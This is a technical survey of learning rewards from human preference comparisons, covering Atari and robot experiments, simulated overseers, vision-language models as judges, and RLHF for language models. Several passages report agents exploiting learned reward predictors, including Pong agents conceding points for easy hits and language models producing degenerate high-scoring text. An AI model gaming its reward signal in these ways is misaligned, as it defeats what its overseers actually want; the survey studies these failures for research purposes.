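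Ibarz and colleagues link reward hacking to the timing of predicted reward. Their predictors matched the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. If a predictor gives reward slightly before the event that earns points, an agent may be able to collect that reward repeatedly without causing the event. While people are still labelling, such behaviour soon appears in the clips, the annotators mark it down, and the next refit corrects the predictor. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen predictors. Even with live labels, scores sometimes dropped temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

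Labels collected during training help less when the annotators themselves prefer the wrong clips, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. Because the contractors prioritised hitting the ball in Pong and Breakout, the agent could sometimes earn more predicted reward by letting the ball past and collecting an easy hit after the restart. In games that require a lot of exploration, the annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In these cases, the predictor could correctly predict which clips the annotators would choose and still train the agent to play in a way none of them wanted.

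McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested reward predictors mainly by training new agents on them. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 2,000 simulated comparisons per run. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of questions, up to a total of eight million steps. For each setting, they fitted ten predictors and trained five new agents on each. Longer training made the original agents better but the new agents worse.

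McKinney and colleagues suggest that this is because a skilled agent produces a narrow set of clips. Most clips from an eight-million-step run showed high-reward running, while those from a one-million-step run ranged from bad to good. A predictor fitted to the narrow set may be able to tell a good run from a slightly better one, but have little basis for telling a beginner's first useful movement from a useless one. The HalfCheetah agents may therefore have failed because the predicted reward gave them too little guidance, whereas the Atari agents found loopholes in it. They say it is unclear whether the two failures have the same cause. In a small grid world, however, training the original agent for longer did not noticeably harm the new ones.

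A larger grid did produce loopholes. It had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent was supposed to stay in the inner room. Because the original agents mostly stayed there, few clips showed the outer room, and predictors gave some places in it falsely high rewards. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five predictors, every new agent did at least as well as its original. Averaging partly cancels errors that differ between predictors, so it reduced the falsely high rewards.

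The two-room grid gives better evidence for using an ensemble than the 2017 tests did. Those tests measured only the agent that trained alongside the predictor. In the grid, the ensemble also made little difference to that agent, and its benefit appeared only when the predictor was reused.

A team that needs only one working agent can discard the predictor after training. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a team has learned a policy and used the reward function only as a training aid. The predictor's failures matter more to a team that wants to train a more powerful agent on the same reward later, or to treat the predictor as a record of what the overseer wanted.

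### Over-optimisation in language models

Similar problems appeared when developers applied the method to language models. McKinney and colleagues cite two early cases. In one, models trained for too long against a reward model learned to exploit it. In the other, the higher a reward model rated two answers, the less accurately it predicted which one people would choose. This is a problem because training pushes the policy toward highly rated answers.

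Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised against those smaller models. The large model's score first rose and then fell during optimisation, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can limit this overoptimisation.

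### The right choice for the wrong reason

More labels cannot correct some errors, because every label fits two explanations. Suppose someone is teaching a robot arm to pick up the larger of two boxes, and the larger box is red in every clip. A preference for large boxes and a preference for red boxes then predict the same answers. If the predictor learns the colour, an error called causal confusion, it will pass every test until a large blue box appears next to a small red one.

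Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using simulated robot arms and pairs of cubes whose colours they later swapped. A standard predictor trained on images of the picking task got 83% of new comparisons right with the original colours but only 17% after the swap. Guessing would give 50%, so the predictor was mostly following the colour. They link over-optimisation to the same weakness, because training a policy on such a reward strengthens features that accompany good behaviour without causing it.

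Their remedy is to ask for a reason along with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a trainable network turns the clip into a vector $\phi$ of the same length. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

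Multiplying each part by a vector for the task description gives its share of the reward. The loss requires the share from $\phi_\parallel$ to explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the two clips in the share from $\phi_\perp$. If the stated reason is size, colour can then influence the reward only to the extent that the network mixes it into the size direction.

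With four tasks trained together from images, the strict version ranked 96% to 100% of pairs correctly after the swap, compared with 53% to 87% for a four-task predictor without reasons. Even without reasons, training on four tasks together worked better than training on one at a time, probably because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. When the predictor received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images, the gains were smaller, and on the pulling task the strict version did slightly worse than the predictor without reasons (86% against 91%). Giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still raised accuracy on the picking task to 78%, compared with 54% for a single-task predictor without reasons.

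A program supplied all of these reasons, and in the cube tasks it always named the true cause. People may not know why they prefer a clip, or may give the reason that is easiest to put into words. But reasons could also reveal disagreements that don't show up in the labels. If one annotator prefers a clip because the box is large and another because it is red, their labels are identical.

### Updating on whole segments

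Error also arises because the predictor learns from the total reward for each clip, but the policy uses its output one step at a time. Rewards of 1, 1 and 1 give the same total as 3, 0 and 0, so a comparison can't distinguish them. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by never using single-step values on their own.

They fit an advantage function $A$ to the comparisons using the regret model, with a Bradley-Terry formula over summed advantages. Each recorded segment $\tau$ then gets a weight based on its total advantage,

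$$w(\tau)=e^{A(\tau)/\lambda},$$

and the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more emphasis on segments that have a higher weight. It does this by maximising

$$\sum_\tau w(\tau)\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

If $\lambda=1$, a segment with a total advantage of 2 gets 7.4 times the weight of a segment with a total of 0. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the best segments dominate, while a larger one brings the method closer to plain imitation. For robot-arm tasks, Taranovic and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that the effective number of segments, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is 10% of the data.

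On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons each, this method succeeded 78% of the time on average. Weighting each step by its own advantage instead lowered success to between 63% and 67%, depending on the type of network. The policy also has little chance to exploit errors in $A$, because it learns only from actions in the recordings. This restriction also limits how far it can improve on the recorded behavior.

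The simulations suited the method in two ways. The recordings came from four policies of different skill, so good actions tended to occur together in the same segment. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that a single weight per segment works less well when good and bad actions are mixed. The simulated overseer also judged segments by the probabilities an expert policy gave to their actions. These probabilities correspond to advantages, and PAWS assumes that an overseer's choices depend on advantages.

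In a small test with people, ten participants each compared 50 pairs of clips for each of two tasks, and each training run used only one participant's answers. On opening a door, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best alternative. On pressing a button, the gap was only two percentage points. This design made the assumption of a single overseer true, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if all 500 comparisons for a task had been used in a single training run.

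### Policies learned straight from comparisons

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, drop the reward predictor altogether. They start from an agent whose objective includes an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$. For such an agent, the best policy $\pi^*$ and the optimal advantage $A^*$ contain the same information, because

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

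The regret model predicts people's choices from summed advantages, so this equation makes it possible to write the prediction in terms of the policy alone:

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\ell_1-\ell_2)}},\qquad \ell_i=\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a^i_t\mid s^i_t).$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and each clip has two steps. The current policy would take the first clip's actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and the second clip's with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. The products are 0.2 and 0.02, so the formula gives the first clip a 0.2/0.22, or 91%, chance of being preferred. If the person prefers it, training makes its actions more likely and the other clip's less likely. The loss is the same cross-entropy used for a reward predictor, but it fits the policy directly.

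This also removes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, since a policy's probabilities must sum to one and its log-probabilities therefore can't all shift by the same amount. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons from someone whose choices follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data, so Hejna and colleagues also describe versions that keep the policy closer to the data.

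In their own robot-arm experiments, the method matched earlier reinforcement learning approaches while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. In tests by Taranovic and colleagues, it succeeded 43% of the time on average with 50 comparisons, compared with 46% for imitating all the recordings. With 500 comparisons, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 57% for imitation.

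Assmus and colleagues also train without a reward predictor, but their method, SP3O, asks new questions throughout training. It puts each pair of segments to an overseer $M$ times and works backwards from $\hat p$, the share of answers that favour the first segment:

$$D=\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}.$$

If 37 out of 50 answers favour the first segment, $D$ is 1.05. $D$ estimates how much better the first segment is, counting both its rewards and what the person expects to happen afterwards. A policy-gradient update then makes the actions in the better segment more likely, by an amount that depends on $D$.

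The analysis behind SP3O also gives a reason for choosing segments of medium length. If people can watch $N$ steps in total per update, divided into segments of $L$ steps, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma}+\nu\,\gamma^{L-1},$$

where $\nu$ is the largest mistake a person makes about what will follow a segment. Longer segments make the first term bigger, because there are fewer of them, and the second term smaller, because more of the outcome is visible. In simulations with the HalfCheetah, the best length increased with the number of steps the overseer could watch, as the formula predicts.

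SP3O needs a huge number of labels. In the robot experiments, a program labeled each pair of segments 50 times. With runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, each update used about 900 pairs, so the full 100 updates would take about 4.5 million labels. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues budgeted for, they would take about 6,000 hours. Assmus and colleagues accept that the method is practical only where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using fixed rules or AI systems as judges.

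The methods make different assumptions about what a person looks at in a clip:

| Method | What the labels train | What choices depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | a reward predictor | summed reward |
| PAWS | an advantage function | regret |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | the policy | regret |
| SP3O | the policy | reward in the clip plus expected reward afterwards |

All four keep the logistic formula and assume that every answer reflects a single standard, which Hejna and colleagues explicitly describe as the reward function of one expert user. SP3O's algorithm defines $M$ as the number of human evaluators but treats their votes as repeated answers from one person, so a firm split between people again looks like one person's mild preference. Asking each evaluator twice would help distinguish these cases, because people with firm preferences would repeat their answers,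 but SP3O keeps only the overall share of votes.

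## Results with simulated and real overseers

Christiano and colleagues tested their method mostly on tasks that already had a reward. They hid the reward from the agent during training and used it afterwards to grade the result. For each task, they compared agents trained on people's labels, on labels from a program that read the reward, and on the reward itself.

### Eight simulated robots

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the predictor learns to reward behavior that usually comes before a high reward, which gives the agent useful guidance sooner.

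Human labels were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, so 700 human labels were worth 350 to 700 simulated labels. On the Ant task, however, human labels did significantly better. The researchers had instructed the contractors to prefer an upright robot, and this guided the agent better than the bonus for staying upright in the built-in reward. The advantage therefore came at least partly from the researchers' knowledge of the task, and they could have programmed the same rule into the simulated overseer.

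The evidence for human labels is thin. Each human result comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five runs. One of the authors labelled the Reacher and Cheetah tasks because time was short. People unfamiliar with the method labelled the other six robot tasks.

The authors also supplied the labels for the new behaviours, which had no score for comparison. Besides the backflip, they taught the Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an agent in Enduro to keep level with other cars with about 1,300. The Enduro agent stayed almost exactly level for much of the episode but had trouble when the background changed. These experiments are closest to the method's real purpose, but they also suit its assumptions best, because the people who chose the goals also judged the clips.

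### Seven Atari games

The Atari agents trained on 5,500 human labels per game. The table lists the 2017 scores of agents trained on simulated labels for six of the games, as Ibarz and colleagues later reported them.

| Game | Score with 3,300 simulated labels | Score with 5,500 | Compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | equal or close |
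| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | close in the end, but slower |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | never equal |
| Space Invaders | not listed | not listed | never equal, but often passed the first level |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | both had difficulty learning |

On most games, agents trained on human labels did as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. The agent trained on human labels failed on Q*bert, where it never got past the first level, but did well on Enduro. An agent that acts at random in Enduro rarely overtakes a car, so it seldom earns the reward it needs to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat the one trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm.

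The 2017 paper mistakenly gives the numbers of simulated labels for Atari as 350, 700 and 1,400, which are the figures for the robot tasks. The same passage then discusses runs with 3,300 labels, and the later list of scores confirms 3,300 and 5,500. Some runs must have used more labels, because the paper reports a Breakout score of 50 "with enough labels", while runs with 3,300 and 5,500 both scored 20.

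Human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels, so 5,500 human labels did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons: contractors made errors, different contractors labelling the same run were inconsistent with each other, and they worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. No experiment separated these explanations. Assigning some runs to a single contractor would have been one way to test whether inconsistency between contractors mattered.

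If more labels are enough to make up the shortfall, the fix is cheap. At the paper's estimate of $36 for 5,000 labels, the extra 2,200 would cost about $16, compared with $25 of computing for each run. The authors concluded that reducing the number of labels needed would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as the labour. But extra labels help only if the existing ones point towards the right goal, and the next study found games where they did not.

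### Nine games with demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore a lot before it scores. Their agents started from an expert's recorded play, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. With about 1,000 comparisons, the agents beat pure imitation of the expert in seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro, they also outscored the expert.

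The simulated results are averages of three runs per game, while each human result is again from a single run. In the table, the scores for simulated labels come from runs that also used extra labels, which a program generated by preferring the expert's clips to the agent's. The last column compares human and simulated labels without these extra labels.

| Game | Simulated labels | True reward | Human labels compared with simulated |
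|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | better |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | clearly worse |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | similar |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | similar |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | clearly worse |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | clearly worse |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | similar |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | similar |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | similar |

Similar results can still be poor. In Private Eye, an agent that learned from comparisons without the automatic labels did much worse than one trained by imitation alone. The agents trained on the true reward had a large advantage, because they received it at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the other agents' experience.

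### Mistakes or a different goal

An agent trained on human labels can score badly for four reasons. The predictor may fit the labels poorly, the agent may fail to maximise the predicted reward, the annotators may make mistakes, or they may want something other than a high score. The first two can also happen with simulated labels. Ibarz and colleagues measured the effect of mistakes by having the simulated overseer mislabel pairs at various rates in all nine games.

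At the contractors' observed error rates of 5% to 10%, labeling mistakes made little difference in most games. They did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, so they explain part of the poor result there. They are a less likely explanation for the poor results in Breakout and Pong, where the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. However, the Pong agent improved significantly with more human labels, so this difference in goals may not fully explain its poor result.

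The experiment can't completely separate mistakes from differences in goals. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers identified the contractors' mistakes. If they counted every label that contradicted the game's score, some of what they counted as mistakes were differences in goals. Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but if all the contractors prefer hitting the ball to scoring, their labels depart from the score in the same direction, and collecting more labels only reinforces that preference in the predictor.

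People also judged Q*bert clips more coarsely than the program did. Their labels didn't capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a short clip, but over 1,000 steps the reward learned from them matched the game's score about as well as the reward learned from simulated labels.

### What a simulated overseer can't test

A program that labels comparisons using the true reward is, by construction, the single, consistent overseer that the mathematics assumes. Results with simulated labels can therefore show whether a method recovers a reward when that assumption is true, but not what happens when it is false. The same reward is also used to score the agent, so the agent's score does not fall if it ignores a quality that the reward leaves out.

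Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, measured how often such a reward agreed with its designer's judgement. They trained a 220-gram drone to fly continuous vertical loops. One researcher wrote a reward for speed along a target circle, with penalties for leaving the plane of the circle and for jerky commands. The same researcher then labelled 1,000 pairs of clips. Excluding 76 ties, the reward and its designer agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, where chance agreement would be 50%. A simulated overseer built from this reward would have disagreed with its designer on about two in five of those pairs.

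Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as smoothness and timing, but other causes may have contributed. The selection rule favoured some pairs on which the predictors disagreed, and many of those may have been hard to judge. The reward also penalises jerky commands, which a viewer can't see directly. The designer judged each pair only once, so it is unknown how often they would have disagreed with themselves.

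The policy trained on the designer's labels flew the loop both in simulation and on the real drone, and the team then taught a vertical figure-eight from human labels without a written reward. With simulated labels, their method reached 88.4% of the score of an agent trained on the written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard method. These scores measure how well each method recovers the written reward, which isn't the same as flying the way the designer prefers.

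Simulated labels are more realistic when the overseer compares whole trajectories, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, but it is then harder for the learner to infer which moments led to the preference.

### Simulated overseers with human faults

*B-Pref* tests methods against simulated overseers that err in specific ways, each created by changing one thing about a perfect overseer.

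| Overseer | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the higher total | no errors |
| Stochastic | chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula | $\beta=1$ |
| Mistaken | gives the opposite answer at random | 10% of answers |
| Short-sighted | gives more weight to the end of the clip | $\gamma=0.9$ |
| Skipping | declines to answer if both clips are poor | threshold below |
| Equal | declares a tie if the totals are close | threshold below |

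The short-sighted overseer multiplies the reward at step $t$ of an $H$-step clip by $\gamma^{H-t}$ before adding. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps then carry about 65% of the total weight. The last two overseers share a threshold,

$$\delta = 0.1\times\frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. This is a tenth of what an average clip earns, so the overseer's standards rise as the agent improves. The skipping overseer discards a pair if even the better clip falls below the threshold, and the equal overseer calls a tie if the two totals differ by less than that.

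The mistaken overseer answers wrongly 10% of the time. Under the 2017 formula, the overseer answers at random 10% of the time, which produces wrong answers only 5% of the time, since half of the random answers would be right by chance.

The benchmark tests PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking robots, with up to 2,000 comparisons, and two robot-arm tasks, with up to 20,000. Each result is the average of the middle half of ten runs. PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, including those from the skipping and equal overseers, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken overseers. On the four-legged robot, the skipping and equal overseers produced better results than the perfect one. Apparently, forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips can be worse than recording a tie, even when the choice is correct.

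*Residual Reward Models* reports results for similar errors on a task where a robot arm presses a button. With a stochastic overseer, PEBBLE succeeded 71.8% of the time. Another method, MRN, succeeded 16.0% of the time when 10% of the labels were wrong and 2.3% when 15% were. Starting from a rough hand-written reward and using the labels only to correct it raised these last two rates to 98.8% and 46.0%. An error rate that hardly mattered in most Atari games can therefore ruin training, depending on the task and method.

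*B-Pref* also tests a common remedy called label smoothing, which hardly helped when 10% of the labels were wrong. The paper presents it as following the random-answer adjustment of 2017, but label smoothing changes the recorded answer from 1 or 0 to 0.95 or 0.05, whereas the 2017 formula changes the predicted probability. If a label contradicts a predicted gap of 10, the slope of the loss is 0.0008 under the 2017 formula but 0.95 with label smoothing, so a smoothed label still has a strong effect on the network. Label smoothing's poor result is therefore little evidence against the 2017 adjustment.

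All six overseers in *B-Pref* use the same reward function, so the benchmark tests the effect of individual errors but not of disagreement within a group. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates a group. Each scripted user has their own weights for three features of the robot's behaviour, and added noise then alters 16% or 28% of the labels. This removes the assumption of a single reward, but the researchers still decide how the users can differ, and real annotators may disagree about other features.

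### Recent studies with human labels

Some recent papers include human labels, usually as a smaller test after the main experiments. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares human and scripted labels on seven datasets of recorded robot behaviour. Four people without a robotics background labelled the robot-arm tasks, and the labels for the walking and hopping robots came from an earlier study. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels.

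That small difference comes from two of the seven collections. With human labels instead of scripted ones, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one collection for a walking robot and from 66.3 to 59.4 on another. On the other five, human labels did marginally better on average (75.6 against 75.2). They also did slightly better on the Hopper, which counts against the idea that people agree with a program when the goal is a visible event, such as an open door, and less when they judge how a robot moves. The scripted results for two of the arm tasks are identical to the last digit, including the spread between runs, so one of them may be a copying error.

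*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses only simulated labels in its main experiments, then tries crowd-sourced ones. The paper suggests that the crowd's labels may contain several distinct patterns of preference, which the tested algorithms would struggle to capture. Its method is designed for a single annotator, and it leaves multiple annotators to future work.

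The user study in *Residual Reward Models* used 400 comparisons to teach a robot arm to open a window, and the agent that started from a rough reward learned faster than PEBBLE. But the volunteers could see each clip's total reward, even though the agent was supposed to learn without access to that reward.

The meaning of "human feedback" isn't always clear in these comparisons. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use labels from old tasks to train a robot on a new one. Graduate students and staff provided 100 labels for each old task. They write in their abstract that the method matches or exceeds others "trained with real human feedback", but the strong competitor it matched learned from labels that a program derived from the true reward, as a stand-in for human judgement. Another competitor received 100 human labels on the new task and performed poorly. Wang and colleagues also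 measure the accuracy of their generated labels against a scripted overseer, so a label that agrees with a person but not with the reward counts as an error.

### Vision-language models as overseers

A vision-language model accepts images along with text, so it can choose which of two pictures of a robot better fits a written description of the task. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, used GPT-5.6 Luna in this way for three robot-arm tasks. In one version, the model gave its choice directly. In another, based on an earlier method, it first wrote an analysis of the two images. The table shows the average success rates over five runs, next to a baseline with access to the true reward.

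| Task | Direct choice | Analysis, then choice | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 89% | 92% | 86% |
| Close a door | 39% | 39% | 100% |
| Press a button | 38% | 28% | 88% |

The model was as good an overseer as the true reward on the drawer task and much worse on the other two. Having it write an analysis first didn't reliably help. Katkuri and colleagues also had the model rank three, four or five images at once, which raised the best results to 54% for the door and 45% for the button. With only five runs, these gains could easily be due to chance.

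These results came from favourable conditions. The researchers looked for tasks where success was easy to see, tried various camera positions, and made the robot transparent so it wouldn't block the view. Their prompts described what to look for, such as the angle of the door, much as the 2017 instructions did for the contractors. The model still had trouble with more complex scenes, especially those involving grasping. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, never produced a successful policy in a preliminary test. The main model ran with reasoning turned off, so a model that thinks for longer might judge better.

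Each run used 728 comparisons, which would take a person about an hour at the rate Ibarz and colleagues budgeted for. Replacing people with a model therefore saves little labour on a single run, but it saves a lot when researchers repeat the training across many tasks, methods and random seeds.

The model also judged still images instead of clips. A still can show how far a door has closed, but not whether it is moving or how the robot got there. The labels therefore describe progress towards the goal but not how the robot moved, which is what mattered to the drone's designer. Wang and colleagues make a related criticism of labels from GPT-4o, an older model, arguing that it judges whether the robot's behaviour looks plausible and misses distinctions that matter for the task.

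A single model with a fixed prompt is closer to the assumed overseer than a team of contractors is, in that it doesn't get tired and receives the same instructions for every comparison. But its errors can be just as consistent. If a nearly closed door looks closed from the chosen camera angle, the model may make the same mistake in every comparison, and more labels will reinforce it. The labels also depend on one description of the task, written by the researchers, so they don't capture any disagreement among the people who will use the robot about how it should behave.

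## The same pipeline in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train it on human comparisons, developers show people responses to the same prompt and ask which is best. A prompt with a whole response therefore takes the place of a clip.

Four papers developed this version of the method between 2019 and 2022. The first three came from OpenAI and had Christiano among their authors. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on summarising Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows many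 kinds of instruction. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a conversational assistant.

| | Clips (2017) | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | two clips, often from different starting states | two or more responses to one prompt |
| Predicted reward | one number per step, summed | one number for the whole response |
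| When the policy receives it | at every step | at the end of the response |
| When people answer | throughout training | mostly in batches, between rounds of training |

### One score for a whole response

The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that each total is now a single score $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Ouyang and colleagues treat the task as a one-step problem, in which the episode ends once the model has responded to a prompt and received its reward.

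This removes one of the difficulties with clips. Comparisons still leave a constant undetermined, and it can now differ from prompt to prompt. But each episode has exactly one reward and the model doesn't choose its prompts, so the constant doesn't affect which response is best.

A single score for a whole response doesn't show which part earned it. If one sentence of a summary is false, the low score applies to the whole summary, and the learning algorithm has to learn from many other summaries which tokens tend to come before low scores. The robots' predictor, by contrast, estimated a reward for each step.

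An annotator can produce many comparisons from one prompt. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four responses, while Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because pairs from the same ranking are closely related. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved this, but as many as 36 comparisons can still come from one person's judgement of one prompt.

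### From live questions to batches

Ziegler and colleagues at first collected human labels while the policy trained, as in the 2017 work. Compared with collecting all the labels beforehand, this made no difference for the style tasks but worked better for summaries. In the paper's detailed results, evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although the introduction gives 71% for Reddit.

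But with live questioning, by the time checks exposed a poor annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches. Developers would collect labels, fit the reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, and then collect labels on the new policy's output.

Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches, and Bai and colleagues repeated the cycle roughly once a week for about five weeks. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, Bai and colleagues' annotators preferred the model trained partly on labels from later rounds. Collecting labels in batches therefore keeps some of the benefit of collecting them during training, but errors in the reward model go uncorrected until the next round.

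### The penalty for drifting

A policy that trains only on predicted reward can end up writing nonsense that scores well. In one test by Ziegler and colleagues, where a program scored text for positive sentiment, a model without any restraint wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They prevented this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

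$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\kappa\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the predicted reward, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving it. The starting model has usually learned from human-written examples. The weight $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Most papers call this weight $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter.

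If both models are equally likely to give a response, the logarithm is 0 and so is the penalty. If training has made the response 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6. Stiennon and colleagues used a weight of 0.05, which makes the penalty 0.23. A response whose predicted reward is higher by that amount should win about 56% of comparisons, so a small improvement can offset the penalty for a large change in probability. The average of the logarithm over the model's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

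The penalty keeps the model's responses varied, as the entropy bonus did for the robots. It also keeps them close to the kind of text that people have judged, which limits over-optimisation. In the style tasks, annotators judged only the style, so Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

But the penalty can't correct a bad reward. In one of their runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and also reversed the penalty in a way that still favoured natural language. Annotators were instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write fluent text that was always sexually explicit.

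The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, use to connect many later methods:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and B's predicted reward is higher by 1, which means people should prefer B in 73% of comparisons. If $\kappa=1$, the best policy gives B 23% of the time. If $\kappa=0.05$, it gives B practically always, so its behaviour doesn't reflect the 27% of judgements that favour A.

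Rearranging the formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can train the policy directly on comparisons without a reward model, much as Contrastive Preference Learning does for robots. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that all the comparisons reflect a single standard.

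The penalty's importance varies. Bai and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Ouyang and colleagues found that training made their model worse at some standard language tests, and that a larger penalty didn't fully fix this. Mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text worked better. Ouyang and colleagues also applied the penalty token by token, which is possible because the logarithm for a response is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. The penalty was then the only part of the reward that distinguished one token from another.

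### Choosing the annotators

Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired annotators because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. The overseer in their mathematics was therefore the research team, and the annotators stood in for it. During paid training, annotators learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept annotators who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It discussed difficult cases with the annotators in a chat room and on calls, and dismissed the worst performers.

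Ziegler and colleagues left quality control to Scale AI, a labelling company. A few trusted annotators first answered a large set of questions. The company then took the questions on which several of them agreed, mixed these into everyone else's work, and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after testing candidates on ranking responses, spotting sensitive content and writing answers to delicate prompts. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. They chose subjectively in the end, but aimed for at least 75% agreement with the researchers on rankings and on sensitive content.

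Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they checked the writing of their most active annotators, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data. They didn't select annotators for agreement, and they mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

| | Between annotators | Between annotators and researchers | Between researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
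| Ziegler and colleagues, style (best of four) | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries (best of four) | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | 72% | 73% | not given |
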